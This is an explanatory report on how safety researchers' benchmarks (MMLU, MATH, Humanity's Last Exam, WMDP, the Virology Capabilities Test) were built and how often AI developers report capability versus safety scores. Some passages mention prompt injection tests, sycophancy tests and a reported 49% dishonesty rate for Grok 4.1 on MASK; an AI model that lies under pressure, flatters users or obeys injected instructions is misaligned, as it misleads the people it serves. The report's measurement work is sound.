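# Why AI developers adopted safety researchers' capability benchmarks more than their safety tools

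## What are MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, and why did safety researchers build them?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Three of the best-known benchmarks test large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, 2020) is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. MATH (2021) consists of competition mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam (2025) is a set of specialist questions that its makers selected because the leading models of the time got them wrong.

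All three benchmarks came largely from one group of academics who worked mainly on AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems reliable and keep them from doing serious harm. The same group also published tests and methods meant to make models safer, but AI developers have reported and used those less. Safety researchers disagree about why, and about whether the group's work has done more to advance AI than to make it safe.

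Dan Hendrycks was first author on both MMLU and MATH. He was then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and much of his earlier research was on robustness, meaning how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) cites several pieces of that work, including a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers misread and a method for training a model to notice unfamiliar inputs. It also cites the group's ETHICS dataset, which tests whether a language model can predict common moral judgements. Hendrycks held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. He now directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which built Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.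 Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of MMLU, also worked on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, such as answer examination questions or solve equations. A safety benchmark looks the same, but its makers intend it to measure a property such as honesty, fairness, refusal of harmful requests or hazardous knowledge. Because the difference is one of intent, the same question can serve both purposes. The roughly 1,000 problems in MMLU's "Moral Scenarios" category, for example, derive from ETHICS. Each describes two actions and asks which is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The Markup's July 2024 investigation, *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, gives an example in which one narrator fakes a stomach ache to leave work early and another locks the parents' gun safe while they sleep. The right choice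 is "Wrong, Not Wrong". Such an item is part of research on human values in ETHICS, but in MMLU a correct answer raises a model's general knowledge score.

Researchers use benchmarks in two ways. In hill-climbing, they change a model, measure it, keep whatever raised the score and repeat. The name comes from search procedures that move uphill one step at a time. In diagnostic use, they run the test to find out whether models have reached some level, and do not optimise for it. A test's makers cannot control how developers use it, since any public test becomes a target once developers compete on it, but they can make hill-climbing easier or harder, for example by including or leaving out a training set. The Markup describes the usual division of a dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, which its builders use to adjust settings, and a test set for the final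 score. MATH comes with a large training set, while MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam do not.

If models keep improving, a benchmark eventually becomes saturated and stops serving either use. Saturation means that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, so researchers need a harder one. They built each of the three tests in response to the saturation of earlier ones.

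### MMLU

By 2020, the best language models were catching up with people on standard tests within about a year of the tests' release. They had surpassed people on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, and roughly matched them on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE. Hendrycks and colleagues saw that models had trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but that existing tests covered almost none of the specialised knowledge in that text.

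Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and others come from undergraduate courses or material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Every question has four options, and each subject has at least 100 test questions. One college biology question concerns a cancer that is caused by a completely recessive allele and affects one person in 400. The model must choose what share of the population carries the allele but will not develop the disease, from options of 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. A textbook rule gives the answer in two steps. People with two copies make up 1/400 of the population, so the allele's frequency is the square root of that, 1/20, and carriers with a single copy make up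 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400.

Each MMLU prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved examples, poses the question and ends with the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers. MMLU deliberately has no training set. The MMLU paper argues that people learn law from books and conversation, and that nobody could learn all of it from a few thousand practice questions, so a test should measure what a model has picked up from general reading.

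Guessing on MMLU yields 25%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the test, estimates that experts would score 89.8%. The estimate uses the 95th-percentile examinee's score where one was available (about 87% for the medical licensing examination) and "an educated guess" elsewhere. No person or panel actually scored 89.8% on MMLU. In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a version of its Gemini model had reached 90.0% and was "the first model to outperform human experts" on the test, as quoted by The Markup. Its score was 0.2 points above the partly guessed estimate for experts.

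The first results were low and uneven. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in four sizes, and the three smaller ones scored about 25%, no better than chance. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model tuned on other question-answering data, scored 48.9%. GPT-3's results ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and it did better on college medicine than on elementary mathematics, though people learn elementary mathematics first. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. It chose 23 as the number of chromosomes in human somatic cells with 97.5% confidence, but the right answer is 46, in 23 pairs. Its average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

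Hendrycks and colleagues' stated purpose for MMLU was mostly diagnostic. They wanted to analyse models across many subjects and expose their blind spots, though they also hoped the test would be "an enduring and informative goalpost". They found it worrying that GPT-3 did especially badly on professional law and moral scenarios, and urged researchers to improve performance on those tasks, which they called "crucial" for aligning future systems with human values. This is the clearest safety argument in the paper. It assumes that a system has to understand law and morality before anyone can hold it to them, which is plausible, but understanding alone is not enough. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to The Markup that a model that marks wrong acts as wrong has not thereby learned good values, and that its score does not make it safe to use in decisions. Hendrycks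 and colleagues gave no comparable safety reason for the other 50-odd subjects, which include accountancy and virology.

MMLU now does little to distinguish leading models. The best models score above 90%, and the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) treat the test as saturated in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

### MATH

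Mathematics was among GPT-3's worst subjects on MMLU, and a few months later much of the same group published a test devoted to it. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, which select the country's strongest young mathematicians. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The researchers wanted to test problem-solving, meaning choosing a promising approach from many and chaining several steps together, rather than tasks like long division, which models could already handle.

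In an easy example, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the question is how many different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7.

MATH questions have no answer options, so the model writes out its own answer. A program extracts the contents of a "boxed" command in the typesetting language LaTeX and compares them with the reference answer. The two must match exactly, except that the program accepts 0.5 for 1/2, ignores spaces and missing units, and allows factors in any order. This makes marking easy and objective, but only the final answer counts. In one example from the MATH paper, a model had to find the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b), for positive a and b with a > b and ab = 8. It wrote a string of invalid inequalities but reached the correct answer, 8.

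MATH requires free-form answers, so blind guessing earns close to nothing. To compare models with people, the researchers picked 20 problems at random and gave six university students an hour to solve them by hand. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, or 40%. Three others solved 13, 14 and 15. A regular at the national olympiad and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each solved 18, and the medallist's two errors were in arithmetic. With so few people and problems, the comparison was rough, as the researchers acknowledged, but it was enough to show that the models, which scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, were far behind.

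MATH offers more help than the other two tests to anyone who wants to raise the score. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, all with full worked solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues added a separate 23-gigabyte training collection, with over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about five million computer-generated ones. After training on it, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 13 billion that had not. Training on the worked solutions as well as the answers raised the best model's score slightly, from 6.3% to 6.9%. When that model wrote out its own steps before answering, its score fell to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that one early mistake led to errors in everything after it, and predicted that the solutions would become more useful once models could write their own steps without such errors.

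They also forecast that, if accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of model size, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which is impossible in practice. They concluded that the field would need new algorithms, and invited the research community to find them. MATH was thus designed as a hill-climbing benchmark. They wrote that solving it would be "of profound practical and intellectual significance", and came closest to a warning when they remarked that a model at 40% would have "ramifications for cheating on homework". Some of the group's interest in safety does show in a short analysis of whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. They found a 68.8% chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% would mean that confidence was useless for spotting errors.

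The extrapolation assumed that methods would stay the same, but they changed. MATH was also saturated by the time of the 2024 models, the first to be tested on Humanity's Last Exam. Many of today's leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, a practice that had lowered scores in 2021.

### Humanity's Last Exam

According to Wikipedia, Hendrycks has said the idea for Humanity's Last Exam came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. Students with a web browser could no longer supply hard enough questions, so the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked specialists for them. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

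To help attract contributors, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Questions had to be original and in clear English, with a short answer that a grader could check and that a quick web search would not turn up. The rules excluded matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction.

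Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before a human reviewed it. A question with a written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that passed this test. Two rounds of expert review reduced these to about 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, from January 2025, had 3,000 questions; the current public set has 2,500. The organisers keep another set private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

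Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the rest cover more than a hundred subjects. About 14% include an image. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small paired bone near a hummingbird's tail. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the others require an exact answer. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks each response against the reference answer and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

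Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Each model has to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the questions where it states 50% confidence. To calculate the error, the evaluators compare stated confidence with actual accuracy across the answers, square the differences, average them and take the square root. A model that states 90% confidence every time and is right 5% of the time has an error of 85 points. The measure comes from the group's safety research. Its implementation was taken from an earlier paper by Hendrycks on making image classifiers more reliable, and the MMLU paper had already applied a similar measure to GPT-3.

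| Model | Released before or after the test | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | before | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | before | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | before | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | before | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | before | 8.5 | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | after | 7.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | after | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | after | 25.3 | 50 |

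The scores at the top of the table are low partly because the makers removed questions that leading models could answer. Models of that generation were therefore bound to score near zero, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would earn up to about 5% of the total, more than GPT-4o scored. The published results include no score for human test-takers. A single expert would presumably fail most of the exam, since few people know both category theory and the anatomy of hummingbirds. "Expert-level" is therefore best understood as the level of the right specialist for each question.

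Calibration error needs similar care because it falls when accuracy rises, even if a model's stated confidence stays the same. The error was 33 points lower for GPT-5 than for o1. If stated confidence had been the same for both models, the gain in accuracy alone would have lowered the error by about 17 points.

The stated purpose of Humanity's Last Exam is mainly diagnostic, and closer to safety than MATH's. It was meant to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing AI's trajectory, its risks and the governance it might need. According to the paper, a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. The January 2025 abstract called the test "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version that *Nature* published a year later softened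 this to "an expert-level" benchmark, and mostly uses the initials HLE instead of the full name.

Scores have since risen about as fast as on the older tests. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page in a third-party web edition of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools, including web search and the ability to run code. To keep the model from looking up the answers, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model read the transcripts and mark as wrong any answers that came from such sources. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing that with o1's 8.0% overstates the gain somewhat, because o1 had no tools. But tools added only about eight points for Mythos Preview, so most of the rise must come from the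 models themselves.

Testers also differ in what they count. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives the earlier Claude Fable 5 a score of 55.5% on its page *All evaluations*. That score covers the 2,158 questions without images, and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the ones Fable 5 declined. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%, still a record at the time. A safeguard can therefore lower a model's score on a capability benchmark.

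A more basic problem is that some of the official answers may be wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The test's makers ran their own checks. In a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole test and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't always mean an answer is wrong, because competent people can read the evidence differently at the frontier of a field. Still, even the makers' lower figure is large for a test whose questions are supposed to have one unambiguous answer.

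The filter against existing models probably made this worse. When a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question as a hard one. Expert reviewers then have to separate the faulty questions from the difficult ones. Faulty questions also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If about 15% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and Fable 5.2's 74.2% would be closer to the maximum than it looks.

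Phan and colleagues responded with HLE-Rolling, a version they revise as corrections come in. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. HLE-Diamond is now one of nine tests in the company's overall ranking of models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It also leaves models little room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis' "Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5" (October 2026).

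## How much more often do developers report capability benchmarks than safety benchmarks?

MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam became well known because developers published scores on them when they released new models. Developers publish scores on safety benchmarks less often, but how much less depends on which documents one counts. They usually announce a new model in a blog post or press release for customers and journalists. Many models also come with a system card (sometimes called a model card), a longer technical document on testing and risks. Safety benchmarks were almost absent from the 2025 announcements, but at least one recent system card contains nearly as many safety tests as capability tests.

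These counts include only published scores, so they leave out tests whose results developers don't publish and methods that developers borrow from safety research without reporting a score.

### Release announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers cited when they announced 139 models in 2025. Seven of the developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are American or European, and four are Chinese. The researchers left out system cards because they wanted to know how developers advertise their models to the public. The developers cited 231 different benchmarks in total, but none for 27 of the models.

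Of these 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) had scores cited by only one developer, and 89 appeared in a single release. Wide use, as with MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, is the exception. A safety benchmark that few developers report is therefore in much the same position as the typical capability benchmark.

Baack and colleagues scored each benchmark by multiplying the number of developers that cited it by the number of releases in which it appeared, then taking the square root. A benchmark that one developer cites in 20 releases scores about 4.5, while one that five developers cite in two releases each scores about 7.1. This keeps a developer with many releases from dominating the ranking. The table shows how the benchmarks relevant to this report ranked, with 1 as the most popular. "Open-weight" means that the developer lets anyone download the trained model, and "fully open-source" means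 that it also publishes what is needed to build the model. A dash means that the researchers gave no rank.

| Benchmark | All models | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 4 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| SimpleQA | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 6 | 10 | – |
| MMLU | 10 | 35 | 6 | 1 |
| MATH | 11 (tied) | 24 | 11 | 2 |
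| MMMLU | 11 (tied) | 8 | 19 | – |

All three of the safety researchers' tests are among the 12 most popular of the 231. But MMLU and MATH rank that high mainly because of open models. Among closed models, which include most of the best-known commercial ones, MMLU ranks only 35th and MATH 24th.

Newer tests have largely replaced both. MMMLU, a translation of MMLU's questions into other languages, is popular with developers of closed models. Developers of open-weight models prefer MMLU-Pro, which adds six wrong options to MMLU's usual four and includes more questions that require multi-step reasoning. In mathematics, the most popular test is the 2025 edition of the AIME, one of the school competitions whose problems Hendrycks and colleagues used in MATH. Other researchers made MMLU-Pro, and the AIME existed long before language models, so Hendrycks's group can take only indirect credit for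 the popularity of either.

Humanity's Last Exam is different, because developers still cite the original. It was the second most widely adopted of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues date to 2025. Developers kept citing it after FutureHouse criticized its official answers in July. More than 60% of its mentions came after that criticism, which Baack and colleagues take as a sign that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. This is fairly weak evidence, since about half of the time between the exam's launch in January and the end of the year fell after July anyway.

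Safety hardly features in these announcements. According to Baack and colleagues, "not a single benchmark" in their dataset addresses bias, potential harms or safety. For example, they found no test of how a model portrays race and gender, or of how well it resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model that reads it. One of the three researchers classified the tests and the others reviewed the results, so a different team might have sorted a few differently.

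SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is the main borderline case. Baack and colleagues classify it as a factuality test, under information retrieval. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists it under "responsible AI", a category that covers safety, fairness and truthfulness. If SimpleQA is a safety benchmark, then the most popular safety benchmark among developers in 2025 was slightly more popular than MMLU, MATH or Humanity's Last Exam. But a model can score higher on SimpleQA just by having learned more facts, so it is at least partly a capability benchmark.

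GPQA Diamond, the second most popular test overall, was created with a safety motive but became a standard capability benchmark, as MMLU did. It consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people cannot easily answer with a web search. The questions were written for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Developers cite the test as a measure of how much their models know and how well they reason.

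### The AI Index tables

Stanford HAI compares seven prominent models in two tables, one for capability benchmarks and the other for safety and responsible-AI benchmarks. Each has nine rows, and a tick means that the developer reported a result. The capability rows include MMLU and its variants, GPQA, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. The safety rows include:

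- BBQ, a test of social bias;
- HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which test whether a model resists harmful requests;
- WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers;
- Cybench, a set of hacking challenges;
- SimpleQA.

| Model | Capability benchmarks (of 9) | Safety and responsible-AI benchmarks (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
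| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The capability table has 36 of 63 possible ticks (57%), and the safety table has five (8%). By this count, developers report capability benchmarks about seven times as often. Stanford HAI adds that it had already noted the same gap in its 2024 and 2025 editions.

The ratio depends heavily on which benchmarks the tables include. The capability table includes several that the industry already treats as standard. Two of the nine safety benchmarks, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, are OpenAI's own manipulation tests, which other developers have less reason to adopt because they come from a competitor. A different set of safety benchmarks might have had more reported scores. But Stanford HAI also included BBQ, HarmBench and WMDP, which are among the better-known public safety benchmarks,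 and most of the models had no published score on those either.

Independent testers do not fill the gap. Stanford HAI looked at three that strongly influence how people judge models: Artificial Analysis, the research group Epoch AI, and Arena, a site that ranks models. The vast majority of their evaluations cover reasoning, coding, mathematics or image handling. Outside groups do run some safety tests, such as HELM Safety and AILuminate, on many models, so a public safety score may exist even when the developer doesn't report one.

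Stanford HAI also states that "almost all" frontier developers report results on capability benchmarks like MMLU. This is reasonable as a claim about developers and a family of tests, but it does not mean that nearly every new model has a reported score on the original MMLU. The capability table puts MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU in one row, so a developer gets a tick for reporting any one of them. Grok 4.1 has no ticks, so no row covers more than six of the seven models.

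Counting releases instead of developers gives lower figures. In the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, AIME 2025 appeared more often than any other benchmark, yet only 46.8% of releases cited it, so MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam must each have appeared in fewer than half. MMMLU appeared in 24.5%. Broad knowledge tests of the kind that MMLU made popular were very common as a group, with 74.5% of releases citing at least one of five such tests: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and MMMU, which uses questions with images.

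### An error in the count for Grok 4.1

The column for xAI's Grok 4.1 is empty, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists two safety benchmarks for that model: WMDP and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

xAI's own *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (17 November 2025) gives WMDP scores of 87% in biology, 84% in chemistry and 84% in cybersecurity. It also reports that the model solved 39% of Cybench's challenges without guidance. Grok 4.1 never succeeded on MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. All three tests have a row in Stanford HAI's safety table, so Grok 4.1 should have three ticks, as many as Claude Opus 4.5.

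With these three added, the safety table has eight ticks out of 63, and the ratio falls from about 7:1 to 4.5:1. Stanford HAI's statement that only Claude Opus 4.5 reports more than two of the safety benchmarks is also wrong, unless the count was meant to exclude system cards, which seems unlikely. Baack and colleagues searched the announcements of 11 developers, including Anthropic, and found no safety benchmarks apart from the borderline SimpleQA. So at least some of the ticks for Claude Opus 4.5 probably came from its system card, which would mean that the count included some developers' system cards but missed xAI's.

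xAI also reported several public safety tests that have no row in the table. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. AgentHarm measures whether it carries out malicious tasks such as fraud, and AgentDojo whether prompt injections can hijack it. The Virology Capabilities Test asks it to find out what has gone wrong in laboratory work with viruses. Hendrycks is a co-author of the virology test, and Mazeika, another of MMLU's makers, is a co-author of MASK. Yet the card gives no score for MMLU, MATH or Humanity's Last Exam. In this document, the usual gap runs the other way.

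Many of the safety scores in the Grok 4.1 card measure dangerous abilities. A higher score on WMDP means the model knows more that could help an attacker, and xAI removed the model's safeguards before the test to see everything it could do. Developers need this safety information to decide which safeguards a model requires, but it doesn't show whether the model is honest or fair. Counting these tests together with honesty and fairness tests as "safety benchmarks" makes reporting on honesty and fairness look more common than it is.

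### System cards and the releases of 2026

Desai and colleagues wrote mainly about whether benchmarks measure what their makers intend, but an appendix lists the benchmarks that developers reported for 11 commercial models. The models come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and date from April 2025 to March 2026. Developers reported MMLU or MMLU-Pro for eight models and at least one safety benchmark for four, a two-to-one ratio that is much lower than Stanford HAI's.

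The appendix covers only the 56 benchmarks studied in the rest of the paper, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. Although the list has more than twice as many safety benchmarks, developers reported only three of them: BBQ for three models, and WMDP and the sycophancy test for Grok 4.1. They reported neither HarmBench nor ETHICS, which comes from the same group as MMLU, for any of the models.

Developers reported only two of the capability benchmarks on the list, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MATH was among the 56, but no developer reported it for any of the 11 models, which fits its low rank among closed models in Baack and colleagues' data. Some "MMLU" entries probably refer to MMMLU, the translated version, which was far more popular for closed models in 2025 than the original.

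A developer with a blank in this appendix may still have reported a safety benchmark. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI had reported a StrongREJECT score for GPT-5.2, but Desai and colleagues list no safety benchmark for that model because StrongREJECT was not among the 56. The appendix is also blank for the beta version of Grok 4.20, released in February 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, seven weeks after the beta, includes results on a modified version of MASK, which was also not among the 56.

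xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) is the most recent of these documents. The next table combines it with the 2026 releases in Desai and colleagues' appendix. "None listed" means that none of their 39 safety benchmarks is listed.

| Model | Release in 2026 | MMLU or a variant | Public safety benchmarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | yes | BBQ and one other bias test | Desai and colleagues |
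| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | yes | BBQ | Desai and colleagues |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February (beta) | none listed | MASK (modified) | Desai and colleagues; xAI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | yes | none listed | Desai and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | yes (MMLU-Pro) | none listed | Desai and colleagues |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | no | WMDP, Virology Capabilities Test, StrongREJECT, part of FORTRESS, MASK (modified) and others | xAI |

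Developers differ widely in which benchmarks they report. Anthropic reported both MMLU and a test of bias for its two models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported MMLU or MMLU-Pro but none of the listed safety benchmarks, and xAI reported safety benchmarks but not MMLU. These differences don't show in an industry average, and in a sample of seven or 11 models, including or excluding one developer can change the result considerably.

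Developers report especially few bias benchmarks. The developers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only one for each model, BBQ, and Desai and colleagues doubt that its accuracy score measures bias at all.

The Grok 4.6 card reports almost as many safety evaluations as capability evaluations, even though its stated primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities. xAI gives each evaluation its own subsection. There are 21 in the chapters on coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search, and 18 in the chapters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, jailbreaks, harmful requests, mental health and behaviour.

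None of the 21 capability evaluations is MMLU, MATH or Humanity's Last Exam. Most require the model to complete long tasks, such as fixing software, preparing legal documents or designing circuits. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all still reported an older question-and-answer test, either MMLU or MMLU-Pro, for models they released in early 2026. But xAI's card includes several safety benchmarks created by safety researchers and none of those researchers' three best-known capability benchmarks.

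The Grok 4.6 card reports almost as many safety evaluations as capability evaluations, but readers can learn less from the safety scores. In all 21 capability evaluations, xAI compares Grok 4.6 with at least one competitor's model, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Only three of the 18 safety evaluations include a competitor, all on cybersecurity. The rest compare Grok 4.6 only with its predecessor, Grok 4.5, so a customer could use the card to compare Grok 4.6 with Claude Opus 5 on writing software but not on honesty. Outside organisations ran most of the capability tests, and only four were xAI's own internal tests, compared with eight of the safety tests.

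Stanford HAI found that developers across the industry test their models for safety but rarely publish results from a shared set of benchmarks that would let outsiders compare the models.

Even a public benchmark loses some of this value if a developer changes it. In November 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was dishonest in 49% of cases on MASK when it reasoned before answering. Nine months later, xAI reported a rate of 1.9% for Grok 4.6, but on a version called MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Without scores for both models on the same version, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the new scoring rule rather than a more honest model.

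## Which safety tools from these researchers did developers take up?

Researchers who worked on MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam also worked on five safety benchmarks and three methods for changing or monitoring models. Hendrycks co-authored the papers that introduced all eight. Developers have clearly taken up two of the benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP, which both measure dangerous knowledge. Developers publish scores on these tests and use them internally, for example when deciding which safeguards a new model needs. There is much less evidence that they use the other six tools, although some of their own methods look similar to them.

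Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the June releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. Anthropic's seven-page table of contents has no heading for ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, WMDP or HarmBench. They were probably not central to Anthropic's testing, though they could still appear in the text, as the Virology Capabilities Test does without a heading.

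For Google's Gemini 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Stanford HAI found no published scores on WMDP or HarmBench, though its count was incomplete.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT, 2025) measures whether a model can help with practical laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. To earn credit, the model must select every true statement and no false ones. Guessing earns very little credit because four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023.

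The test is also hard for people. The 36 expert virologists SecureBio recruited scored 22.1% on average. Anthropic reports 56% for Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI reports 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reports 63.1% when every refusal is counted as correct. This is a cautious upper limit on what the model knows, because it may know the answers to questions it declines.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use VCT to help decide how dangerous a model is. Anthropic assesses whether a model could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, a level of ability it calls CB-1. VCT is one of three automated tests for this, alongside exercises with human experts, and Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average. OpenAI uses VCT as one of four tests to judge whether a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. Its VCT threshold is higher, at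 31%, which is its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI applies the safeguards it reserves for such models.

This is the strongest case of uptake among the eight tools, because the results bear on a decision about safeguards. But the test now does little to distinguish models that need safeguards from those that don't. Anthropic reports scores of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, all more than twice the experts' average. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests because they may be saturated.

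More companies may use VCT than publish scores on it. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores on the test, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. However, companies with access to the test may not all use it.

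Developers have credited the Center for AI Safety unevenly for VCT. Anthropic added a note on the center's contribution two days after publishing the June system card. OpenAI attributes the questions to SecureBio alone.

### WMDP

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) presented it as a public alternative to developers' private tests, which covered only a few specific risks and were not available to outside researchers for developing safeguards. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to build. It initially had 4,157 questions, and has 3,668 in the paper's conference version.

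A public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels: general science, specialist knowledge close to something dangerous, and the dangerous information itself. They wrote questions only about the middle level, assuming that a model without this knowledge would also lack the dangerous information that builds on it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

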